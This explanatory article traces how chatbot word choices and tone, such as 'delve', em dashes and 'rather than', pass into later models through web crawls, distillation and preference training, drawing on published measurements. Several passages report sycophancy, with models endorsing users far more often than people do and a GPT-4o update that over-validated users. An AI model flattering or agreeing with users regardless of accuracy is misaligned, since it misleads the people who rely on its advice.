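# How Chatbot Vocabulary and Tone Spread into Later AI Models

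## How a chatbot's prose can reach the training data of a later model

Developers build each new model from enormous collections of text. Chatbots now write some of that text, so the habits of one model can turn up in the next. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model, a program that writes one word or piece of a word at a time according to what is likely to follow the text so far. Chatbots favour certain words, openings, sentence patterns and formatting, which together make up assistant style. Marker words are words that chatbots use far more often than people did before 2022. The most familiar is "delve", which was rare in biomedical writing until authors could get help from a chatbot.

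In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) took 10,000 abstracts from 2020 from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise each one and then write a new abstract from the summary. They compared word counts in the two sets to find the words that the chatbot overuses, then kept the 21 whose use in published abstracts had also jumped by 2024 with no discovery or world event to explain it. "Delves" topped the list, rising from about one use to about seventy per five million words.

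Next, authors paste the chatbot's sentences into their papers. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, quote an example from a 2023 abstract, "By meticulously delving into the intricate web connecting". The abstract goes online, alongside blog posts and product pages that people produced the same way. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, copies all of these pages. A developer then trains a new model on the copies, and the model learns to predict "delve" where the copied pages use it. Juzek and Ward predicted this last step, that today's language will become the training data of tomorrow's models, but did not test it.

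### The stages of training

Older models' text can enter at any stage of building a chatbot. Pretraining is the first stage. The model works through a very large corpus of web pages, books, code and conversations, and at every point it has to predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the words which really came next become a little more probable. The quantity that the algorithm pushes down is the cross-entropy loss:

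loss = − Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual word wₜ after seeing the words before it. If the model gave "delves" a chance of one in a thousand, that position adds 6.9 to the loss; at one in ten it adds 2.3. Nothing in the sum separates a fact from a turn of phrase, or a human author from a machine, so a corpus full of chatbot sentences teaches chatbot phrasing along with whatever the sentences are about.

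Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not yet behave as an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting a forum quarrel or a politician's speech well requires some model of the person speaking. They call the characters that a base model can simulate in this way personas. A finished chatbot's persona is the character it presents, meaning its self-description, manner, attitudes and values.

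Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects example prompts and answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers, typically with the same loss as in pretraining. The new model therefore copies the wording of the person or model that wrote the answers.

In preference training, which comes next, the model produces several answers to one prompt, raters say which they prefer, and further training makes answers of that kind more likely. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often train a reward model on their rankings and use it to score answers instead. Machine prose can enter the training data at this stage too. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used two reward models for its model R1, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and trained both on ranked answers written by models, according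 to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote. Distillation is one use of it, in which a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run.

### Three routes

Chatbot prose can enter a new model's training data when a developer collects web text for pretraining, fine-tunes on the outputs of another developer's model, or reuses the outputs of its own models.

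Chatbot text can enter a later model's training data through web crawls without anyone deciding to include it. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces a passage in which DeepSeek states that it pretrained its base model only on plain web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. The company acknowledges that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have acquired knowledge indirectly. This explanation also served DeepSeek's interests. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) recounts that media reports had suggested OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, and chatbot text on the web is a more innocent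 explanation for any resemblance. Still, the presence of that text is hard to dispute, and it affects nearly every developer that crawls the web. DeepSeek did not say how much of its corpus came from chatbots.

Fine-tuning on the output of another developer's model is deliberate, and it supplies that model's text in a far more concentrated form. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) traces the technique, known as distillation, to 2006, when Rich Caruana's team trained a small classifier on labels produced by a larger model. It credits Geoffrey Hinton and others with the terms "teacher" and "student" in 2015. As late as October 2024, OpenAI was encouraging customers to distil its models through its own paid service.

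In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and the company has a stake in the dispute. Later that year Anthropic made an accusation against Alibaba involving 28.8 million conversations.

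Other evidence supports the general account of this practice but does not confirm those numbers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation from American models had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Developers who distil want the teacher's skill at code or reasoning, but the answers they collect also contain the teacher's phrasing. Unless the developer rewrites those answers, the student trains on both.

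Training on outputs from a developer's own models is probably the most common route and the hardest to observe from outside. Anthropic says leading laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller versions for customers. DeepSeek reused fine-tuning data from its earlier chatbot, V3, when it trained R1.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several of the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. While training a playful "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI used a reward signal that tended to score answers with creature words higher, and those words became more frequent in the answers the model generated during training. According to OpenAI, reusing such answers as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples strengthens the habit. Its staff searched the SFT data of a later model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

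These routes can also combine. Web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models went into the training data for DeepSeek's base model, and DeepSeek built R1 on that base model. Techzine notes that developers then used R1 as the teacher for much smaller models, some with as few as 1.5 billion parameters. There is some documentation for each step, but it doesn't establish whether any particular word passed through all of them, or whether a word found in the smaller models came from this chain.

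### Inheritance and convergence

Two models can share a habit because one trained on the other's text (inheritance) or because their developers trained them in similar ways, with no text passing between them (convergence).

The goblins are the natural example of inheritance. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and its training examples were full of them. But OpenAI removed the faulty reward signal only after GPT-5.5's training had begun, so the signal may have encouraged the habit again, alongside the reused text.

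Two developers' models could both come to overuse a word like "nuanced" without either training on the other's text, if the raters each developer hires share a preference for such words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's model Llama continue the same biomedical abstracts. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the post-trained version used it 51.4 times. They then asked people to choose between paired abstracts of similar length and content, one of which contained more of the words that the post-trained model overused. Participants chose that version 52.4% of the time, based on the 4,039 ratings left after the researchers discarded almost half. This preference is slight, but preference training uses very many comparisons and could amplify it. The experiment does not show that any two actual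 models converged in this way.

The best way to test whether a model picked up a word from a teacher model is a controlled training run. A researcher fine-tunes one copy of a base model on the teacher's answers and another on answers from a different source, keeps everything else the same, and counts the word in both models' output. Published comparisons are seldom this clean, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1, two reasoning models built from the same base model, come close enough to be useful. Before R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on a small set of worked reasoning examples. Human annotators had rewritten some of these in a conversational, first-person style, and a language model had rewritten more in the same style, with people checking the result. R1-Zero was not trained on these examples. It tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, whereas R1 wrote "I" more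 often, as the examples did. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the two models' training also differed in other ways.

Outsiders can rarely run such a test on a leading model because, as Juzek and Ward note of their own question, building language models that differ in one factor at a time takes vast resources. They can instead compare models by the date their training data ends. A model whose data ends before November 2022 cannot have been trained on ChatGPT's answers, so a habit that appears only in models with later data is consistent with inheritance. But the corpus, the raters and the reward signals also change from one model to the next. A before-and-after comparison becomes persuasive when the developer also knows when a particular batch of text was added and can inspect it, as OpenAI could.

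A habit shared by two models is stronger evidence of inheritance when developers are unlikely to arrive at it independently. If nine developers in ten would end up with a given construction without ever seeing a rival's text, finding it in two models is almost worthless as evidence. If only one in a hundred would, the same finding could be as much as a hundred times more likely if one model inherited the habit than if both developed it independently.

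The "not X but Y" sentence, a well-known chatbot habit, is nearly worthless as evidence that one model learned from another's prose. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes it to copywriting, motivational posts and landing pages on the web, and to raters who reward it, and every developer has access to both. The paper calls this attribution inferential because it did not compare a base model with its post-trained version. A fondness for goblins is much better evidence because it is rare and arbitrary, and a misspelling or an invented name would also be good evidence.

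### Words as a proxy for values

A model's values are harder to measure than its use of a word like "delve", which anyone with a corpus can count. Researchers have to infer values from what the model writes in many situations, and no simple count corresponds to honesty or to a political leaning. This difficulty makes what may be called the proxy claim attractive. It holds that words and values pass together from one model to a later one through the text the earlier model writes, so the measurable spread of the words indicates how much else the later model has taken over.

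A model that picks up an earlier chatbot's words may also pick up its values, because the training loss rewards reproducing the whole text, including its attitudes, and because narrow changes of wording sometimes bring wide changes of character. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38, as it was in the 1880s. They interpret the old names as evidence about what sort of character was speaking, and think the model's whole character changed to fit. They also expect that a developer who leaves emotional expression alone in post-training will get a model that imitates the emotional manner of earlier AI assistants. However, shared words don't always indicate shared values. Two models may have come to use the same word independently. Even an inherited word may have come from web pages, while the developer settled the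 model's values later, in post-training, with its own examples and raters. A developer can also remove the words but keep the rest of the text, so that the words become less frequent while everything else still gets through. A model's manner may also be only a matter of style. DeepSeek cautions that R1's vivid first-person reasoning mostly reflects its engineers' stylistic choices and should not be taken as a sign of human-like intelligence.

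## What marks assistant prose and how training produces it

Nearly every feature of assistant style also occurs in ordinary English. People used the word "delve", praised each other's questions and made bulleted lists long before ChatGPT, so one occurrence is weak evidence of who wrote a text, and researchers measure how often these features occur. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the reader needs at that point. By this definition, repeating technical terms in a manual is not a tic, and neither is reassuring someone who has just had bad news, but the same phrases become tics when they appear regardless of context.

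### The kinds of marks

The best-known marks are words such as "delve", "intricate", "pivotal", "underscore", "nuanced" and "tapestry". They are slightly formal, and most fit a sentence on almost any subject, so they are easy to overuse and convenient to count.

Chatbots also tend to open with flattery ("That's a great question!") or sympathy ("I completely understand your concern") and to close by offering more help. Flattery often accompanies sycophancy, which means agreeing with users whether or not they are right, although a model can praise a question and still correct the user. Users seem to like being agreed with. Wu and colleagues cite experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, in which eleven models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than human respondents did. Advice that validated participants made them less willing to accept responsibility or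 mend a quarrel, yet they gave higher ratings to the assistants that offered it.

In contrast constructions such as "X rather than Y", "X, not Y", "it's not X, it's Y" and "not only X but Y", the writer brings up one thing to play it down in favour of another, or to top it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry study by Druck and colleagues that compared 10,000 web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 that nine recent models wrote on the same topics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used such corrective phrasing at roughly twelve times the human rate.

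Some chatbots also overuse em dashes, the long dashes that set off a clause, and many answer casual questions with headings, bullet points and bold text. They also write too much. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of questions that call for brief answers to measure how much chatbots add in hedges, boilerplate and unneeded explanation. They cite earlier work suggesting that preference training and evaluation by other models both reward longer answers even when the quality is the same.

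### One tendency, many idiolects

Models from different developers do not all have the same tics. For the April 2026 version of *The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models*, Wu and colleagues gave 10,000 prompts in ten task categories, in English and Chinese, to eight models from American and Chinese developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and xAI's Grok 4.2. They scored the 160,000 answers on a Verbal Tic Index, a composite measure of how common tics are. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.590, and DeepSeek V3.2 lowest, at 0.295. Tics accumulated over long conversations and were more frequent in subjective tasks. In a separate evaluation, 120 people found more sycophantic answers less natural (a correlation of −0.87).

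The ranking is at best weak evidence that developers differ, because the team has since replaced the version of the paper it comes from. By 1 October 2026 they had turned the paper into a literature review, which omits the April measurements and for which they collected no model responses.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, offer firmer evidence. They gave models the first 500 words of texts from a corpus of contemporary British English and asked the post-trained models to continue in the same style. They compared each continuation with the human author's own by scoring the texts on six dimensions rather than counting individual words. The linguist Douglas Biber derived these dimensions, such as narrative versus non-narrative prose, from 67 grammatical features in 1988. Human writers' style also drifts within a text, so the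 researchers measured each model's average shift against the variation between the two halves of the human originals.

Most models shifted the prose in the same directions, making it more informational, less conversational and less abstract, and spelling out references where the original had relied on the situation. The size of the shift varied greatly, and some models continued the original style very closely. Milička and colleagues attribute the shared direction to similar training data, much of it from public web crawls, and to the models' shared architecture. They call a model's own manner an "aidiolect", after idiolect, the linguistic term for one person's way of using language. They included davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, because they could not rule out that newer base models had trained on chatbot output. They compare it to steel made before the first atomic tests, which is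 free of contamination from fallout.

Model families differ more sharply in punctuation. For *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for thousand-word essays on ten everyday topics. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09, DeepSeek V3 used 6.95, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 3.53, and Meta's two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by human writers averaged 3.23 but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so em dash counts would often fail to distinguish a chatbot from a person. They would work better for distinguishing GPT-4.1 from Llama, and differences like this allow a classifier to identify a model by its prose.

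### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Preference training can turn a leaning that raters would hardly notice in themselves into a habit that every reader notices. The usual model of a rater's choice between two answers, A and B, is

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is a score for how good the rater finds an answer. A reward model learns r from a large number of such choices. Suppose raters choose A 52.4% of the time. The gap between the two scores is then ln(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.096. Further training raises the probability of high-scoring answers while holding the model near its starting point, and in the ideal case it ends at

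p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where y is an answer and β sets how firmly the training holds the model back. The model's chance of writing A, relative to its chance of writing B, therefore grows by a factor of e^(0.096/β). With β at 0.1, a common setting, the factor is 2.6. Five rounds of training, each of which starts from the model that the last one produced, multiply to a factor of about 120.

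Real training falls short of this ideal. The reward model scores many other qualities of an answer at the same time, and it can learn a cruder version of what raters like. Length is the example developers know best. Raters prefer longer answers, and models trained on their choices write longer ones. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite work that attributes much of the measured gain from preference training to length alone, and other work showing that raters and reward models favour lists, bold text, links and emojis. Models can learn flattery in the same way. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too eager to validate its users. The company's standard evaluations and preference signals had missed the change.

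The 52.4% figure comes from Juzek and Ward, whose participants slightly preferred abstracts with more of Llama's overused words. To find those words, the pair split 9,853 abstracts from 2020 in half and had the base and post-trained versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 continue the first halves. "Nuanced" showed the largest rise. "Underscore" went from 4.3 uses per million words to 124.9, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2. Of the 814 words that the post-trained version used significantly more than the base version, 813 were also more frequent than in the real second halves. The list contains 28 of the 32 words that earlier papers had identified as overused by chatbots.

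Meta used preference training on Llama 3, and Juzek and Ward consider it the most likely cause of the change. But their comparison cannot isolate its effect, because the post-trained version had also been through supervised fine-tuning. They know of no evidence that fine-tuning contributes to word overuse, but a model that learns to reproduce example answers could pick up "underscore" from them before any rater saw its output.

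The second half of the study therefore imitated the rating procedure. The researchers had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keyword summaries, and they scored each version by its words. A word's score was the percentage increase in its frequency from the base model to the post-trained model, divided by a thousand. "Nuanced" scored 8.3, "revolutionize" 1.16 and "of" 0.002. The researchers kept the 30 abstracts with the widest gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring versions, matched for length. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

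They then recruited 400 participants online from countries in the Global South where English is an official or widely used language, because technology companies often hire raters there. Nine in ten were from Africa. Each participant compared 20 pairs and also saw trap items with instructions to press a particular button. The researchers excluded 158 people who failed the traps, and others who rushed or dropped out. The 52.4% figure is based on the remaining participants.

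The statistical support for this result is weaker than it appears. The main test gives a probability below 0.01 that chance alone would produce such a split, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant supplied up to twenty of them. A regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs estimates the preference at 0.524, with a z-value of 33.2. That z-value compares 0.524 with zero, rather than with the 0.5 expected by chance. The reported numbers imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the preference is only about one and a half standard errors above chance, below the usual threshold of about two.

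The word "nuanced" also complicates the results. One use of it scores more than the average wordy version's total, so the pairs containing it had by far the widest gaps in score. In those pairs, participants chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% in the rest. The word that rose most in Llama was therefore one that these raters, if anything, disliked. Juzek and Ward suspect that readers had begun to find it conspicuous, as they had "delve". Raters who worked for Meta earlier may not have minded it. The experiment also did not test "delve", because the researchers removed every version containing any of the 21 most notorious words.

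### The rise of "rather than"

Zamaraeva and colleagues traced one of the contrast constructions, "rather than", from published papers back to the data that developers use in preference training. They counted the phrase in 4,744 papers from 2019 in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for natural language processing (NLP), and in 1,821 papers submitted to or accepted by the same family of conferences from January to September 2026. It occurred 0.134 times per 1,000 words in 2019 and 0.993 times in 2026. The share of papers containing it at least once rose from 36% to 94%, and the average 2026 paper used it eight times.

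Matches for "X, not Y" rose from 0.049 to 0.201 per 1,000 words between the 2019 and 2026 papers. Only 38% of the 2019 matches were genuine, against 94% in 2026, so the corrected increase is about tenfold. Over the same period, "instead of" fell from 0.165 to 0.105 per 1,000 words and "as opposed to" fell from 0.025 to 0.007, so the rise does not simply reflect authors comparing more things.

To see how models write on their own, the team gave three OpenAI models the titles and abstracts of 200 papers from each period and asked them to write a full paper for each. GPT-4o reviewed each draft, and the model that wrote it then revised it. A smaller run of about 45 papers from each period covered three Claude models and Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released its intermediate versions. The table gives uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words in the first drafts.

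| Writer | From 2019 abstracts | From 2026 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| The papers' own authors | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Tülu 3 8B after preference training | 0.09 | 0.22 |
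| Tülu 3 8B, final version | 0.04 | 0.21 |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, used the phrase about as rarely as papers from 2019 did. Both newer OpenAI models used it in every paper they wrote. The Claude models used it at almost exactly the same rate as human-signed papers from 2026. This would be expected if many of those papers were written with help from a similar model, but it doesn't prove that they were. Every model also used the phrase more when it started from a 2026 abstract, probably because those abstracts already had the newer style and the models continued it.

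Two authors, both experienced reviewers, then read 1,000 uses without knowing where each came from and marked the ones that annoyed them. One marked 11.5% of the 2026 uses and 1.6% of the 2019 uses. The other marked 8.3% of the 2026 uses and none from 2019. Only 19 uses annoyed both. The marked uses tended to make the rejected alternative look bad, sometimes by presenting a position that no competent researcher holds.

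Zamaraeva and colleagues use the term "disavowal" for a contrast in which writers mention a stronger claim only to say they aren't making it, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". They found no disavowals among the 2019 uses or GPT-4o's in the sample they coded, but disavowals made up 10.6% of the uses in the 2026 papers and 28.4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

#### Do raters reward the phrase?

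The team looked for the origin of the habit in four public datasets of paired answers, where a judge had marked the preferred answer in each pair. Models judged the pairs in UltraFeedback (61,000 pairs) and the Tülu 3 data (270,000), and people judged those in HelpSteer2 (7,000) and HelpSteer3 (22,000). The numbers below are odds ratios adjusted for answer length. A value of 1.37 means that an answer containing the phrase had 37% higher odds of being preferred.

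| Dataset (judge) | rather than | instead of | X, not Y | not X but Y | not only X but Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.24 | 0.94 | 1.39 |
| Tülu 3 data (GPT-4o) | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.14 |
| HelpSteer2 (people) | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| HelpSteer3 (people) | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.35 | 1.25 | 1.13 |

Human judges favoured "rather than" more than the model judges did. In the formula above, odds of 1.37 correspond to a score gap of 0.31, and one ideal round with β at 0.1 would multiply the probability of an answer with the phrase by about 23, relative to an equally good answer without it. But the comparison controls only for length, and answers that contain "rather than" may also be better reasoned or more careful, which judges may have rewarded.

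A more direct test used four open reward models, all from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The researchers took 424 sentences from the papers and scored each as written and again with the "rather than" clause deleted. All four models scored the full sentences higher on average. Replacing the clause with an equally long one that drew no contrast recovered between 54% and 70% of the gain, so most of the gain came from the extra text. The original clause still scored higher than its replacement in every model. For three of the four, the gain from the clause was larger in the uses that had annoyed one of the two readers.

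Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the habit is a side effect of training models to seem honest and careful about their claims. Naming a cruder or bolder claim and then declining to make it is an easy way to look careful. This may read well in a single answer. Preference training compares only single answers, so its data don't capture how irritating the move becomes when readers meet it eight times in a paper, and in paper after paper.

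One part of this account can be tested experimentally, because UltraFeedback added a randomly drawn principle, such as helpfulness or honesty, to the instructions behind each of its 256,000 answers. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, and lowered the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32%. Because the principles were assigned at random, the instructions caused these differences. An instruction to state an explicit confidence level lowered the odds of "rather than" (odds ratio 0.85), which doesn't fit well with the idea that caution about one's claims produces the phrase. The effects are small, the models date from 2023, and an instruction in a prompt differs from a training objective.

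#### The evidence from Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is evidence against the idea that preference training taught models to write "rather than", because the phrase did not become steadily more common from one stage of its training to the next. With 2019 abstracts, it appeared in 3 of 45 papers after supervised fine-tuning, in 6 after preference training and in 3 from the final version. The final stage rewards answers that a program can check. One commentator, Salvaggio, has blamed that kind of training for "it's not X, it's Y", but it did not make "rather than" more common here.

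This result is weaker than it seems, because the judge behind Tülu's preference data hardly favoured the phrase. With an odds ratio of 1.09, one ideal round with β at 0.1 would multiply the phrase's relative chance by 2.4, and a doubling from three papers is easy to miss. The test does show that post-training doesn't always produce a rate like GPT-6 Sol's. Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that the habit must come from the commercial developers' preference data and objectives, which outsiders cannot inspect. Newer commercial models may instead have trained on text in which the phrase was already common. The pattern in the table, with GPT-4o low and its successors high, fits either explanation.

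### Two further explanations

#### Em dashes as leftover markdown

Freeburg, an independent researcher, proposed in March 2026 that the em dash is what remains of markdown when a model has to write plain prose. Markdown is a simple notation in which asterisks make text bold, hash signs make headings, and hyphens make list items and dividing lines. Much of the well-organised text on the web uses it, especially software documentation and question-and-answer sites. Freeburg argues that models learn from this text that a dash marks the boundary between two units. A model told to write prose then drops the headings and bullets but keeps the em dash, because it is also legitimate punctuation. Preference training strengthens or weakens the habit, depending on the developer.

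Freeburg tested this by asking the same twelve models for essays again, this time telling them to use flowing prose and no markdown. Headings, bullets and bold text disappeared almost entirely. Em dashes fell by only 14% in GPT-4.1 and 22% in DeepSeek V3, but by 98% in Claude Opus 4.6 and to zero in Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 em dashes per 1,000 words when explicitly told not to use any.

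The experiment shows that some models keep using em dashes, but it provides little evidence that markdown is the cause. Human essayists use em dashes without markdown. If the models' em dashes came from markdown, the models that use the most markdown should also use the most em dashes, but the two are only loosely related. Per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 had less than one markdown feature and 9.09 em dashes, while GPT-4o Mini had six markdown features and 4.16 em dashes.

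The only comparison of a model before and after post-training also provides little support for the theory. Llama's base version produced 4 em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000. Freeburg interprets this as the latent tendency that markdown installed, but the rate is less than a sixth of the average in the human essays. Post-training then reduced it to zero. Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is hard to refute, since a high rate counts as amplification and a low rate as suppression. A proper test would need a model trained on almost no markdown, and nobody has published one.

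Freeburg also discusses two rival explanations. One, suggested by the software engineer Sean Goedecke in 2025, is that models learned to use em dashes from digitised nineteenth-century books, which are full of them. The other is that raters may reward prose that sounds educated. Nobody has tested either against the markdown theory.

#### "Delve" and the raters' English

The other explanation is the English that raters themselves use. Technology companies hire many raters in African countries and elsewhere in the Global South, where the local English may use words such as "delve" more readily. Juzek and Ward trace the suggestion to Alex Hern's technology newsletter for the *Guardian* in April 2024 and to a blog post by Hesam Sheikh. If it were right, chatbots would have spread one region's formal English to the rest of the world, and complaints about that English would come mostly from readers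 in richer countries.

The idea is plausible but so far has no direct support. In their earlier paper on "delve", Juzek and Ward investigated where the overused words came from, but they later wrote that they had not substantiated the idea. Their 2025 experiment could not settle the matter because all the participants came from the Global South, with no group from elsewhere for comparison. The participants' coolness towards "nuanced" is weak evidence against the idea, at least for that word.

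The raters' age or the rating task itself could also produce the same preferences. Rating companies tend to employ young people, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived, so raters may have passed on the taste of their generation. Raters who have to skim two unfamiliar abstracts in a minute may take an impressive word as a sign of quality, wherever they grew up. Juzek and Ward leave the choice between these explanations to future research. Researchers could distinguish between them by showing the same pairs of texts to raters of different ages and countries, and by varying the time raters have.

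Raters' home dialects and hourly quotas do not explain all of these features. Neither factor applies to GPT-4, yet as a judge it favoured answers with "not only X but Y" about as strongly as human raters did. It had presumably learned human preferences in its own training, so raters may also influence further models through the AI judges that replaced them.

### Marks change with each model generation

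Any list of the marks of assistant prose goes out of date within a model generation or two. GPT-4o used "rather than" less often than human authors, but GPT-6 Sol, working from the same 2019 abstracts, used it about 25 times as often as GPT-4o. Em dash use fell from 10.62 per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1 to 1.43 in GPT-5.4, below the human average. Freeburg attributes the drop to deliberate tuning, citing OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's public acknowledgement that the company had adjusted em dash frequency in response to users.

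Suppressing one phrase may lead a model to use a similar one more. When GPT-6 Sol revised its papers based on 2026 abstracts, its use of "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 per 1,000 words, but "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94, so the two together became slightly more common. People also edit out such phrases. Zamaraeva and colleagues used Claude to draft much of their paper and, among other changes, deleted ten uses of "rather than" that it had introduced.

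New marks also appear as people put models to new uses. In June, a Claude user complained on slhck.info (2026) that its reports describe how they differ from earlier drafts. Claude wrote headings saying that a finding had been "Retracted" or that its cause was "Misstated", which meant nothing to a reader who had never seen the previous version. Most of what is known about the newest models comes from individual accounts like this one. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for current releases. They found a user who thought GPT-6 Astra's prose dense and tiring, others who found Claude Opus 5.5 clearer than its predecessor, and a Chinese forum thread about coined expressions in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A model's style can also change while its name stays the same. In September 2026, Xiaomi replaced the model behind its MiMo-V2.6-Pro service to reduce repeated tool calls, and kept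 the name.

Readers' own lists of the marks of model prose are no more reliable. Two members of the antithesis team who had taken no part in the annoyance ratings judged whether short passages came from a person or a model. Both were more inclined to suspect a model when a passage contained "rather than", but neither could tell the GPT papers from human papers of 2019 better than chance. A list based on GPT-4o's prose would have left out "rather than", and one based on GPT-4.1's would have put the em dash near the top and missed most of what GPT-5.4 writes.

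## Marker words in research papers since 2022

The marks of chatbot prose change from one model to the next, so a list compiled in advance will miss some of them. Kobak and colleagues therefore started without one. In the 2025 *Science Advances* version of their paper, they searched PubMed's English abstracts from 2010 to 2024, more than 15 million of them, for words that had become much more common than their earlier use would predict. They took the idea from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths in a pandemic year with the number expected from earlier years.

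### Excess vocabulary

The method measures how common a word is by the share of a year's abstracts that contain it at least once, so an abstract with five uses of "crucial" counts once. To estimate what that share would have been in 2024 without chatbots, the researchers extended the trend between 2021 and 2022 by two more years:

q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 · max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

Here q is the expected share for 2024. The researchers left out 2023 because chatbots could already have affected it. The "max" term treats a falling trend as flat, so q is never lower than the 2022 share, which makes the estimated excess more conservative. If a word appeared in 0.10% of abstracts in 2021 and 0.12% in 2022, its expected share in 2024 is 0.12 + 2 × 0.02, or 0.16%.

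They then compared q with p, the share they observed in 2024, using the ratio p/q to find rare words whose use multiplied and the gap p − q to find common words that spread to many more abstracts. For example, a rise from 0.1% of abstracts to 1% has a ratio of 10 and a gap of 0.9 percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 60% has a ratio of 1.2 and a gap of 10 points. "Delves" had a ratio of 28.0, "underscores" 13.8 and "showcasing" 10.7. The gap was 5.2 points for "potential", 4.1 for "findings" and 3.7 for "crucial".

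Medical vocabulary changes every year, so the researchers ran the same calculation for each year back to 2013. It picked up "ebola" in 2015 (ratio 9.9) and "zika" in 2017 (40.4), but until 2019 no word had a gap of more than one point. Covid then produced ratios above 1,000 and gaps of up to 6 points. The number of excess words peaked at 190 during the pandemic and reached 454 in 2024. These totals count "delve" and "delves" as separate words.

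The kinds of words that became more common are better evidence that chatbots caused the jump than its size is. The pandemic produced a jump too, so size alone cannot show the cause. The researchers sorted all 900 excess words from 2013 to 2024 into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate", without seeing which year each word came from. The pandemic's excess words were almost all content words, and most content words were nouns. The excess words of 2024 were almost all style words, and two-thirds of these 379 style words were verbs. A new disease gives biologists new things to name, but no discovery explains why so many of them began using verbs such as "showcasing" at the same time.

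The excess share of abstracts containing a single word gives a minimum for the share that went through a chatbot. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and chatbots account for the excess, they must have processed at least 5.2% of all abstracts. The true share is higher, because a chatbot can edit an abstract without adding the word, or edit one whose author would have used it anyway. To raise the minimum, the researchers compared the observed and expected shares of abstracts containing at least one word from a set. An abstract with several of these words counts only once, so the estimate is not inflated when such words appear together.

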